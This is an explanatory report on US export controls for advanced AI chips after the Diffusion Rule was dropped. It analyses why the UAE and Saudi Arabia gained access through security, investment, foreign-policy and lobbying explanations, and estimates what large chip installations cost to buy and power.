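Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds that Kessler, the head of BIS, had told his staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

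BIS's reasons for reversing the rule were mostly about business and diplomacy. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, quotes BIS as arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not argue that these countries had become safer since January, so the reversal counts against the security explanation. BIS did not abandon security, however, and at the same time issued new guidance that, in Kharon's reading, focused more narrowly on China's access.

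Lobbying may have contributed to the rule's removal in May. Nvidia had opposed the rule publicly, and National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* reports that large AI infrastructure companies with data center projects in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and India had also pressed for its removal. But foreign governments were complaining at the same time, and a new administration had taken office with different priorities. The timing fits all three causes. Lobbying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because chip companies' opposition had not been enough to stop the rule in January.

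The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS announced its end, and the law firm Pillsbury describes companies having to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. One uncertainty was whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Germany still needed a license for an H100. The rule had narrowed the older headquarters test, which covers Chinese-owned firms abroad, to weaker chips because its own worldwide license requirement already covered the strongest, but BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. BIS guidance issued on May 31, 2026 confirmed that the subsidiary did need a license, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

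Replacing the Diffusion Rule with another general rule proved difficult. The United Arab Emirates got its own agreement. BIS sent a new rule for White House review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). On November 19, 2026, BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, and the older license requirements for the D groups came back into force. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the 2025 rule's chip manufacturing exception, which lets private firms outside D:5 and Macau develop, produce and store advanced chips without a license.

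## Why did the United Arab Emirates get license-free access?

On May 15, 2025, two days after the Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule, President Trump unveiled an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in Abu Dhabi. BIS took another 14 months to let the Emirati government and a few named companies buy advanced chips without a license. By then, the UAE had helped the United States in a war with Iran and pledged to invest more than a trillion dollars in America. The UAE's main AI company had cut many of its ties to China, and a firm linked to that company's chairman had reportedly bought 49% of a cryptocurrency business founded by the Trump family and another family. There is therefore some evidence for each of the four explanations, and the best ways to tell them apart are the order of events and the wording of the rule.

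### Why Washington distrusted G42

G42 is an AI and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. American officials worried that chips sold to G42 could end up serving Chinese customers. The company's data centers added to the suspicion because they were full of Chinese technology until about 2024, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). When BIS extended the license requirement to the UAE and other countries in 2023, it was concerned that China might obtain chips through intermediaries.

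G42 responded by removing its Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it and took a seat on its board. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes a binding agreement that gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Microsoft said both governments backed the agreement. As an auditor, Microsoft had a conflict of interest, because G42 also moved work onto its cloud. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would break with China completely.

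### What the two governments agreed in May 2025

The agreement centered on a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) commits the United States to deepening technology cooperation, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center on the site. The US Department of Commerce announced that G42 would build the campus, run it with several American companies, and power it with nuclear, solar and gas plants.

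In return, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to a White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

The deal's best-known number, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, comes from two unnamed people who described a draft to Reuters (Karen Freifeld, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*). G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and American companies operating in the UAE would share the rest. The arrangement would run at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030.

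The Diffusion Rule would have allowed far less. If the chips were B200s, with a TPP of about 36,000 each, one year's supply would come to:

500,000 × 36,000 = 18 billion TPP

The Diffusion Rule capped ordinary licenses in the UAE at 790 million TPP over three years, and the draft allowed about 23 times as much in a single year. Vetted firms could have exceeded that cap, so G42's own share is a fairer comparison. Its 100,000 chips would have come to 3.6 billion TPP, whereas under the Diffusion Rule a company that had passed every security check could have held about 1.6 billion in one country by the end of 2025.

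The UAE could not have powered all these chips at once. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's newer chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, 500,000 chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts, but the campus was to open in 2026 with 200 megawatts, enough for 70,000. American companies could have put some chips elsewhere in the country, but in the first years the pace of construction would probably have limited the UAE more than the quota did.

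### A year of waiting

The agreement did not remove the license requirement, and approvals came slowly. In October 2025 BIS issued licenses for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, after the UAE committed to a matching investment in the United States, according to TechInformed. G42 did not get its own approval until November, when BIS also granted one to its Saudi rival Humain. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, and that it attached strict security and reporting conditions.

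G42 offered Washington more oversight. At a hearing in Congress in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said G42 had promised to set up a "common operating picture", according to TNW. This monitoring system would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's chips in the UAE in breach of export rules. In April the State Department said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). But the department credited G42 with a separate "Regulated Technology Environment" that was already running, and it tied continued access to "demonstrable security compliance".

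By then the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the new campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Libnanews (2026).

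Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years. After the war began, they went directly to the White House, according to a Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. They cited India, which had won better trade treatment after the United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The UAE had received the same designation in September 2024, under President Biden, but that had not changed its position under the export rules.

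The UAE's first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips arrived on May 8, 2026, almost a year after the agreement. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said his country was "not hedging" between American technology and anyone else's, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026).

### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS's rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on July 10, 2026. BIS removed the UAE from two of the groups for countries of concern, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology), and added it to A:5, the group for close partners.

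Advanced chips had required a license for the UAE because the country was in group D:4. Moving from D:4 to A:5 would normally have lifted that requirement for every buyer in the country, but BIS kept it for the UAE specifically and exempted only the buyers on a new list of approved entities. Most companies in the UAE therefore still need a license for advanced chips, even though A:5 is the most favored country group.

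Membership of A:5 also opens up a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers certain military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil and gas production and nuclear power. BIS restricted this too, to the buyers it named:

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
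| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes, until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" license applications | No |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies | No | No |

A bank in Dubai that wants its own H200s must still apply for a license. So must a state-owned oil company, because BIS approved government agencies but not state-owned corporations. G42 can't order the chips and pass them to the bank, because the final recipient and every end user must be approved, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise exporters in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved buyer such as the Ministry of Defense can order, whereas the draft agreement had a limit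 of 500,000 a year.

Companies not on the list can ask to join it. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. BIS considers national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the company's record of following the rules.

The Defense Department can review ordinary license applications, but it has no stated role in this procedure, which also omits the usual appeals between departments. Licenses for G42 had caused disputes inside the administration. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a former Commerce official who said there would no longer be room for such debate. Since the Pentagon had earlier expressed doubts about G42, ending the debate may have been part of the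 purpose.

G42 and Core42 have the least secure place on the list. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that they would have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that BIS did not define the phrase. A company could become American by moving its headquarters, selling most of its shares to Americans or setting up a new American parent, and these changes would give the U.S. government very different amounts of control. The regulation itself is stricter, ending their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 would depend on BIS to act even if it had American owners.

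License-free sales are also not subject to the conditions that BIS can attach to a license. Just Security notes that earlier limits on Chinese customers using Emirati data centers remotely were license conditions, so they would not apply to new shipments to approved buyers. For about four months, BIS thus gave up its main tool for controlling who rented the new chips, though its general rules against forbidden users and uses still applied. In November 2026, BIS restricted exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

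BIS classified the rule as "not significant" for regulatory review. It expected exporters to file about 50 fewer license applications a year and to save $950 in paperwork. Experts cited by the Wall Street Journal thought the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS justified the upgrade partly by the two countries' military relationship. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, their 2024 defense partnership, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the 2026 war. It also called the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a source of over $1 trillion in foreign direct investment. BIS did not say whether that figure counted money already invested or relied on the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion.

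The remaining reason was the UAE's own export controls. BIS described the country as a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and mentioned that an American export control officer is stationed there. It did not identify any recent improvement that made the July upgrade possible.

BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), presents A:5 membership as recognition of the military partnership and of the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. It describes the approval of chips as consistent with the May 2025 framework and adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. Read literally, the release attributes the UAE's access to drones and satellites to its defense ties, and its access to chips to an investment agreement that predated the war.

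### The World Liberty Financial dealings

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Donald Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Two of its deals involved firms connected to Sheikh Tahnoon.

In January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Tahnoon reportedly agreed to pay about $500 million for 49% of World Liberty. Neither side disclosed the purchase at the time. According to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

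The other deal involved MGX, which Tahnoon also chairs. MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty. Each USD1 token is supposed to stay worth one dollar, and the issuer holds reserves to back it. World Liberty did not get to keep the $2 billion, but an issuer can earn interest on its reserves. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. The deal also gave a newly launched token a very large first user.

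World Liberty announced the MGX deal about two weeks before the May 2025 chip agreement. The New York Times drew attention to the timing in an investigation, which the watchdog group Accountable.US publicized. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. World Liberty denied any link between the deals, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest.

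The July 2026 rule revived the argument because it named MGX. Warren (2026), in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, pointed to the 49% stake and to a $263 million gain for the President that she linked to the stake. She called the rule corrupt and wanted Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, notes that nothing in the rule shows that the financial dealings influenced it, though a regulation would be unlikely to contain such evidence.

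### Did the risk fall?

The security explanation fits events fairly well up to the spring of 2026. G42 gave up Chinese equipment, accepted an American auditor and set up a controlled computing environment, and its access to chips grew as it took these steps. G42 attributes its approval partly to years of work with several American administrations. Concern about leaks would also explain why BIS kept the license requirement for buyers it had not vetted and gave G42 a shorter and narrower approval than it gave Microsoft.

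Security explains much less of BIS's decision to drop the licenses in July. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The common operating picture was still under discussion in April, so BIS may have removed the conditions on new chips before at least one of the intended replacements was ready. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help with Iran did not prove it could keep a data center secure.

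The UAE's placement in country group A:5 raises a similar doubt. Freifeld reports that the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, which are groups of states that agree on which weapons-related goods to restrict. Emirati officials cited India as a precedent, but India had joined three of the four main regimes before BIS moved it to A:5 in 2018.

A defender could call the nine-month approval a probation period. G42 has a strong reason to behave well until April 2027 because BIS can remove it from the list if it does not. American ownership would also give the US government more oversight of the company. But the security case would be stronger if BIS had kept the reporting conditions in G42's earlier licenses until G42 became American, because they would have helped BIS check the company's behavior.

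### Investment, electricity and the war

Money mattered, as the capital explanation predicts. The framework required the UAE to match its own data centers with American ones, and officials held back licenses while they pressed for the investment. TNW puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE project at $30 billion. At that price, 5 gigawatts would cost $150 billion in Abu Dhabi, and matching them in the United States would cost a similar amount, about a tenth of the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge.

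Investment alone had not been enough, since the UAE had made its promises by May 2025 and still needed a license for every purchase a year later. Its trade minister told Bloomberg in July 2026 that investment was ahead of schedule, so paying what it had pledged may have helped. But no published account describes a new commitment that would explain the change that month.

The war is an unusually good test of explanations for the UAE's license-free access because it made the country less attractive as a site for data centers and more valuable as a partner. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States, according to a model by some of the Just Security article's contributors. With an assumed six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and an annual insurance premium of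 0.5% of the capital invested, a data center in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States. Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March.

If Washington had mainly wanted the UAE's electricity and speed of construction, its interest should have weakened when missiles were falling on the Gulf. Instead, BIS gave the country better access than ever. This is evidence against the energy half of the capital and energy explanation, at least as an account of the timing. It is weaker evidence against the investment half, because the UAE could still build data centers in Ohio or Texas during the attacks.

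The foreign-policy explanation best explains the timing. The UAE supported the United States in a war, its officials asked the White House for a reward that another defense partner had already received, and they got it within about five months of the war's start. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the rule was a reward for that help. The rule also lifted restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programs, which an agreement about data centers would not explain.

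But the war can't explain why the United States agreed, nine months before it began, to supply chips. It also doesn't explain why BIS kept the license requirement for ordinary Emirati companies or put an expiry date on G42's approval. If BIS had only wanted to reward the country, it could more simply have moved the UAE to A:5 and let the usual exemption apply.

Critics also point to Israel, which fought in the same war but was not added to A:5. Foreign policy doesn't easily explain Israel's exclusion for military and dual-use goods. The exclusion matters less for chips, because ordinary Israeli companies were already exempt from the license requirement, and ordinary Emirati companies did not become exempt in July. Saudi Arabia is a better comparison because it also faced Iranian retaliation and still needed licenses. Foreign policy can explain the difference if the UAE did more in the war,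 though that is hard to measure from outside.

The most likely explanation combines the two. The investment agreement established that the UAE would get chips and roughly which companies would receive them. American officials then argued for a year about licenses, and the UAE's help in the war gave the White House a reason to end the argument in the country's favor. This explanation fits BIS's account, but it relies on official statements and journalists' unnamed sources, which can't rule out a motive that officials did not disclose.

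### How much could the private dealings explain?

The lobbying explanation covers two kinds of influence. Emirati officials clearly lobbied the White House, and American companies stood to gain, since Nvidia would sell more chips and eight American companies got places on the list. It is much harder to tell whether the President's family business affected the outcome.

At the February hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had bought its access. He argued that this assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, when the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. The objection is reasonable, since the UAE had plenty to offer in public, but private ties could still have affected the speed of the decision, the leniency of its terms or the choice of companies, even if some agreement would have happened without them.

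The timing is ambiguous too. The World Liberty purchase and the MGX deal both came before the May 2025 framework, which fits with someone buying access. But G42 waited ten months after the purchase for its first approval and about 18 months for license-free treatment, which seems slow if the president had agreed to a bargain. The delay might only mean that lower-level officials resisted the White House. Just Security does describe bureaucratic infighting, but that would have slowed an honest agreement just as much.

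BIS named one investment firm, MGX, for favorable review and gave no reason for choosing it. Capital may explain the choice, because MGX is an important investor in American AI, with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The other explanations account for this detail least well. Security doesn't explain the choice, because BIS mentioned no safeguards at MGX, and the UAE's help in the war could have justified favoring any Emirati firm.

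Other details fit badly with the idea that Tahnoon bought the rule. MGX, the firm that used World Liberty's stablecoin, got only a promise about its license applications, which is weaker than what G42 or Oracle received. G42 got a deadline and a demand to become American. These are poor terms for someone who had paid $500 million for the rule. The evidence shows a serious conflict of interest at the time of the decision, but not that the conflict changed the decision.

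### What April 2027 could reveal

G42 has begun preparing for the deadline. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TNW. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. G42 has made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

Since BIS left "U.S. companies" undefined, officials will have to decide what qualifies, and their choice should reveal more about their reasons than the July announcement did. If they insist on American control over who uses the chips, that will fit the security explanation. A sale that brings in American money while Tahnoon keeps control would suggest that investment or private ties mattered more. If BIS extends the approval without any change, and G42's safeguards have not improved, the security explanation will be hard to defend in G42's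 case. A refusal while the UAE was still helping against Iran would be the hardest result to reconcile with the foreign-policy explanation.

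## Can a state gain access by offering investment or energy?

The UAE's promise to match its own data centers with ones in the United States suggests that a government can buy access to advanced chips. Washington might make investment in the United States a condition of large sales, or the promise might show only that a state needs money and electricity to use the chips. If investment is a condition, Washington could refuse a country that has plenty of spare power but little money to invest. If it isn't, a poor country could get a license and still have too few power stations to run the chips, and no change in American policy would fix that.

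### What Saudi Arabia promised and what it got

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and needed a license for advanced chips. In May 2025, when President Trump visited Riyadh, Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. Humain was still waiting for its license in October, when its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise never to buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The Saudi government also had to give assurances before the kingdom could buy advanced chips, according to a document seen by Alper and Nellis of Reuters.

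On November 18, 2025, during a visit to Washington, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised Saudi Arabia's investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. The next day, the Commerce Department authorized Humain and the UAE's G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced AI processor at the time.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and did not mention investment. Officials have not published those requirements. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* cites people familiar with the matter, who said the broader agreements with both countries had terms against passing technology to foreign adversaries but would not describe the conditions on the licenses. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called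 the approvals a blueprint for other nations and asked the department to publish the requirements. Until it does, other governments will know roughly what Saudi Arabia received without knowing everything it agreed to.

The pledge came on Tuesday and the chips on Wednesday, which looks like a purchase, but the evidence also fits the foreign-policy and security explanations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) lists many other agreements from that week, including a strategic defense agreement, future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets, the sale of nearly 300 tanks, a memorandum on AI, and deals on nuclear energy and critical minerals. Under the foreign-policy explanation, we would expect chips in such a week too. Humain's guarantees fit the security explanation, and Hawkins reports that the months of negotiation had dealt partly with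 risks involving China.

The size of the pledge is another reason to doubt that Saudi Arabia made it to get this license. Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025) puts the value of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. The Saudi pledge grew by almost 400 times that amount in one day. Saudi Arabia also expects a return on its investments, so the pledge would cost it less than $1 trillion, and the White House gave no timetable for the investments. If the pledge gained Saudi Arabia anything, it was probably goodwill across the whole relationship, including the jets and the tanks.

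The Commerce Department also did not allocate chips in proportion to the money pledged. The UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion, about 40% more than Saudi Arabia, but the UAE's G42 got the same allowance as Saudi Arabia's Humain. The comparison is imperfect because BIS had already licensed Microsoft and Oracle to use advanced chips in the UAE. Still, the equal allowances look more like a diplomatic effort to treat two rivals evenly than a response to the size of their pledges.

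On the day of the approval, Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. That is about 17 times its allowance. But chips that Humain installs in an American data center don't need an export license, so investing in the United States can give a foreign company computing power directly, whether or not it also earns favor in Washington. The Gulf states' investment pledges may therefore be less of a sacrifice than they appear, because a company that can't import enough chips has its own reasons to build data centers there.

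### A draft rule that attached investment to large orders

In early March 2026, reporters learned that the Commerce Department was considering a general rule that could make investment a formal condition. The draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, including exports to allies, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Where the Diffusion Rule had ranked countries, the new draft sorted buyers mainly by how many chips they wanted. The document that Alper and Nellis saw had four levels:

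| Size of the installation | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that kept them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees |

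If the "or" in the last row gave governments a choice, a trusted but poor state could have offered guarantees instead of investing. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which relies on media reports, describes both as compulsory. In that case, no state could have gone above 200,000 chips without investing in America. Alper and Nellis saw the document, so their version deserves more weight. But they also wrote that officials were only "considering" these conditions, and the officials may not have decided whether to require both.

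Regulating order size makes sense if the worry is security. A thousand chips that can't be linked together are of little use for training a frontier model, while 200,000 in one place could train several. Monitoring and site visits also make smuggling harder. Investment in American data centers neither limits how many chips a buyer can gather in one place nor makes smuggling harder. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration who now works at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made roughly this distinction when he told Reuters that the rule could help against diversion to China, but that its worldwide license requirements were "overly broad". They made him suspect that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than it wanted security.

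The investment condition could be defended as a way to keep a large share of the world's computing power in the United States, a respectable aim that the Diffusion Rule also pursued. But owning a data center in Ohio doesn't make the owner's Emirati data center any harder to steal from. The aim has nothing to do with how far Washington can trust a particular buyer, so it doesn't support the security explanation.

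The Commerce Department's own defense supports the view that investment mattered. The department wrote on X that it did not want to return to Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, praised its "historic Middle East agreements" and said officials were discussing "formalizing that approach". In both agreements, as Alper and Nellis point out, the buyer's government had promised to invest in the United States. The statement is some of the best evidence that the department saw investment as part of the bargain, even though it had named only security and reporting in its November 2025 announcement.

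The draft would have changed the rules considerably for allies. The Fudan analysis gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Under the rules then in force, a British company could install any number of chips in Britain without a license. Under the draft, an installation of that size would have involved the British government and American inspectors, and perhaps a demand for British money.

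The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule before it could be tested. The withdrawal appeared on Friday, March 13, on the website of the Office of Management and Budget, which runs White House reviews of new rules. An administration official described any discussion of the draft as preliminary, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A White House official was more critical, telling Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls, according to the Fudan analysis.

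The withdrawal is weak evidence that officials had turned against asking rich buyers to invest. They dropped a worldwide permit system that had alarmed chip companies, and shares in Nvidia and AMD had fallen by about 2% on news of it. They may still have liked the idea of an investment condition. Leaving the condition unwritten also suits negotiators better, since they can vary the amount they ask of each government, from nothing to a trillion dollars.

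Most close allies currently face no investment condition because their companies don't need a license. Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), and Israeli buyers were already exempt. Any investment condition would apply only to states that need a license, so the capital explanation can help account for which of those states get approved, but not for which states need a license.

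### What 200,000 chips cost to buy and run

The draft's strictest conditions would have begun at an order of 200,000 GB300s. Whether a state could use that many chips can be partly calculated.

The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. On that figure:

200,000 ÷ 500,000 × 1,000 megawatts = 400 megawatts

A more recent project suggests a higher number. In October 2026 Humain announced an expansion of up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 Nvidia chips, as reported in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is 3.1 kilowatts per chip:

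200,000 × 84 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 620 megawatts

Humain's plan includes Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems, which may draw more power per chip, so 620 megawatts is probably a high estimate for GB300s. If the data center ran continuously for a year, it would use between 3.5 and 5.4 terawatt-hours of electricity.

For the chips alone, the price of $1 billion for 35,000 gives:

200,000 × $1 billion ÷ 35,000 ≈ $5.7 billion

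That leaves out much of what a working data center needs. The 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE project reportedly costs $30 billion, and at the same cost per megawatt, a site of 400 to 620 megawatts would cost about $12 billion to $19 billion. A November 2026 deal offers a rough check. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values up to 300,000 chips at "tens of billions of dollars". If that means at least $20 billion, 200,000 chips would cost at least $13 billion. This is more than twice the $5.7 billion figure, probably because it reflects newer chips and includes the servers around them.

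Saudi Arabia generates more than 400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and its government budgeted about $350 billion of spending for 2026. Kenya generates about 14 terawatt-hours, and its budget for the 2025–26 fiscal year was about $33 billion. For the two countries, one such data center would mean:

| | Saudi Arabia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a year's electricity | About 1% | 25–39% |
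| Cost as a share of a year's government spending | 3–5% | 36–58% |
| The same, if the state also paid for a matching data center in the United States | 7–11% | 73–115% |

The last row assumes an investment promise like the UAE's. Saudi Arabia could afford one, but Kenya would have to spend roughly its entire budget for a year. A rule requiring matching investment for large orders would therefore have excluded most of the world, even though it applied equally to everyone.

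Kenya's budget may matter less than the comparison suggests, because an American cloud company could pay for a data center there if it expected enough customers. Electricity is harder to bring in from abroad than money. A company can build its own power plant next to the data center, but that takes time and raises the cost, so a company with a choice of sites will usually prefer one that already has electricity.

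A country can benefit from far fewer than 200,000 chips. A thousand GB300s would cost about $29 million at the Saudi price and draw 2 or 3 megawatts, which Kenya could manage. They would be too few to train a frontier model, but they could run existing ones for universities, banks and government offices. Money and electricity limit how many chips a state can use, but rarely prevent it from having any.

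Rich buyers also need time to build. Humain's systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, were serving customers by August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The expansion announced in October was to start in the last quarter of the year and continue into 2027. Its 27,000 chips are less than a twentieth of the 600,000 that Humain had said it would buy. The full 600,000 would need between 1.2 and 1.9 gigawatts, so Humain still has much to build, even with a trillion dollars promised and a license granted.

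### Does the American AI Exports Program help states that can't pay?

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad as complete systems. The department's International Trade Administration, which helps American companies sell overseas, runs the resulting American AI Exports Program. The program is now called the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence".

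A "full-stack" package contains every layer of technology a customer needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) lists the layers as hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular sectors. A health ministry, for instance, could buy servers, tools for preparing its records, a model, the security around it and an application for doctors from one group of companies. The software company Salesforce offers a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, uses both its own and other companies' models, and includes a platform for AI agents, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

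The program takes two kinds of bid. A "pre-set" consortium must cover the full stack and keep its package on offer to any suitable buyer. An "on-demand" consortium forms around a single foreign deal and supplies only the layers it requires, which gives smaller companies a chance to take part. Companies submitted 78 applications for full-stack packages between April and June 2026. On November 16, the Commerce Department named the first 33 pre-set consortia. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead them, and several lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Applications for on-demand deals opened on November 30.

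American commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments and companies what the department calls a "menu" of the chosen packages. A consortium whose package is on the menu gets priority in government-to-government talks, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. IANS notes that it does not get an export contract. The exporter also still needs a license wherever it needed one before. So far the program has approved sellers, and no foreign state has gained access to chips through the November selections alone.

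Even so, the financing weakens the claim that Washington demands investment from everyone it supplies. In the Gulf, the buyer promised to invest in the United States, but under the exports program the US government may help the buyer finance American products. The executive order behind the program, quoted by CyberScoop, aims to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide". If that is the goal, a poor country can offer to adopt American technology. Its ministries and companies will have to choose someone's technology, and Washington would prefer that they not choose China's.

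How much the program helps a poor country depends on who buys. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned that the program could end up approving deals the industry would have pursued anyway, when it should serve as economic statecraft. The worry has some basis, because companies propose the packages, and a company would rather sell to a rich Gulf fund than to a government that needs a loan. A sale to a country that could not have afforded a package without American financing would be a sign that the program is widening access. If most customers could have paid cash, that would suggest the program mainly serves the companies whose products it offers.

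### Has energy ever been a condition?

Electricity appears in the agreements between governments but not among the published tests for a license. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership on the day of Humain's approval. It builds on Saudi advantages in "land, energy and geography", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). Those advantages are a reason to build data centers in the kingdom, but they do not oblige the United States to license more chips if Saudi Arabia builds more power plants.

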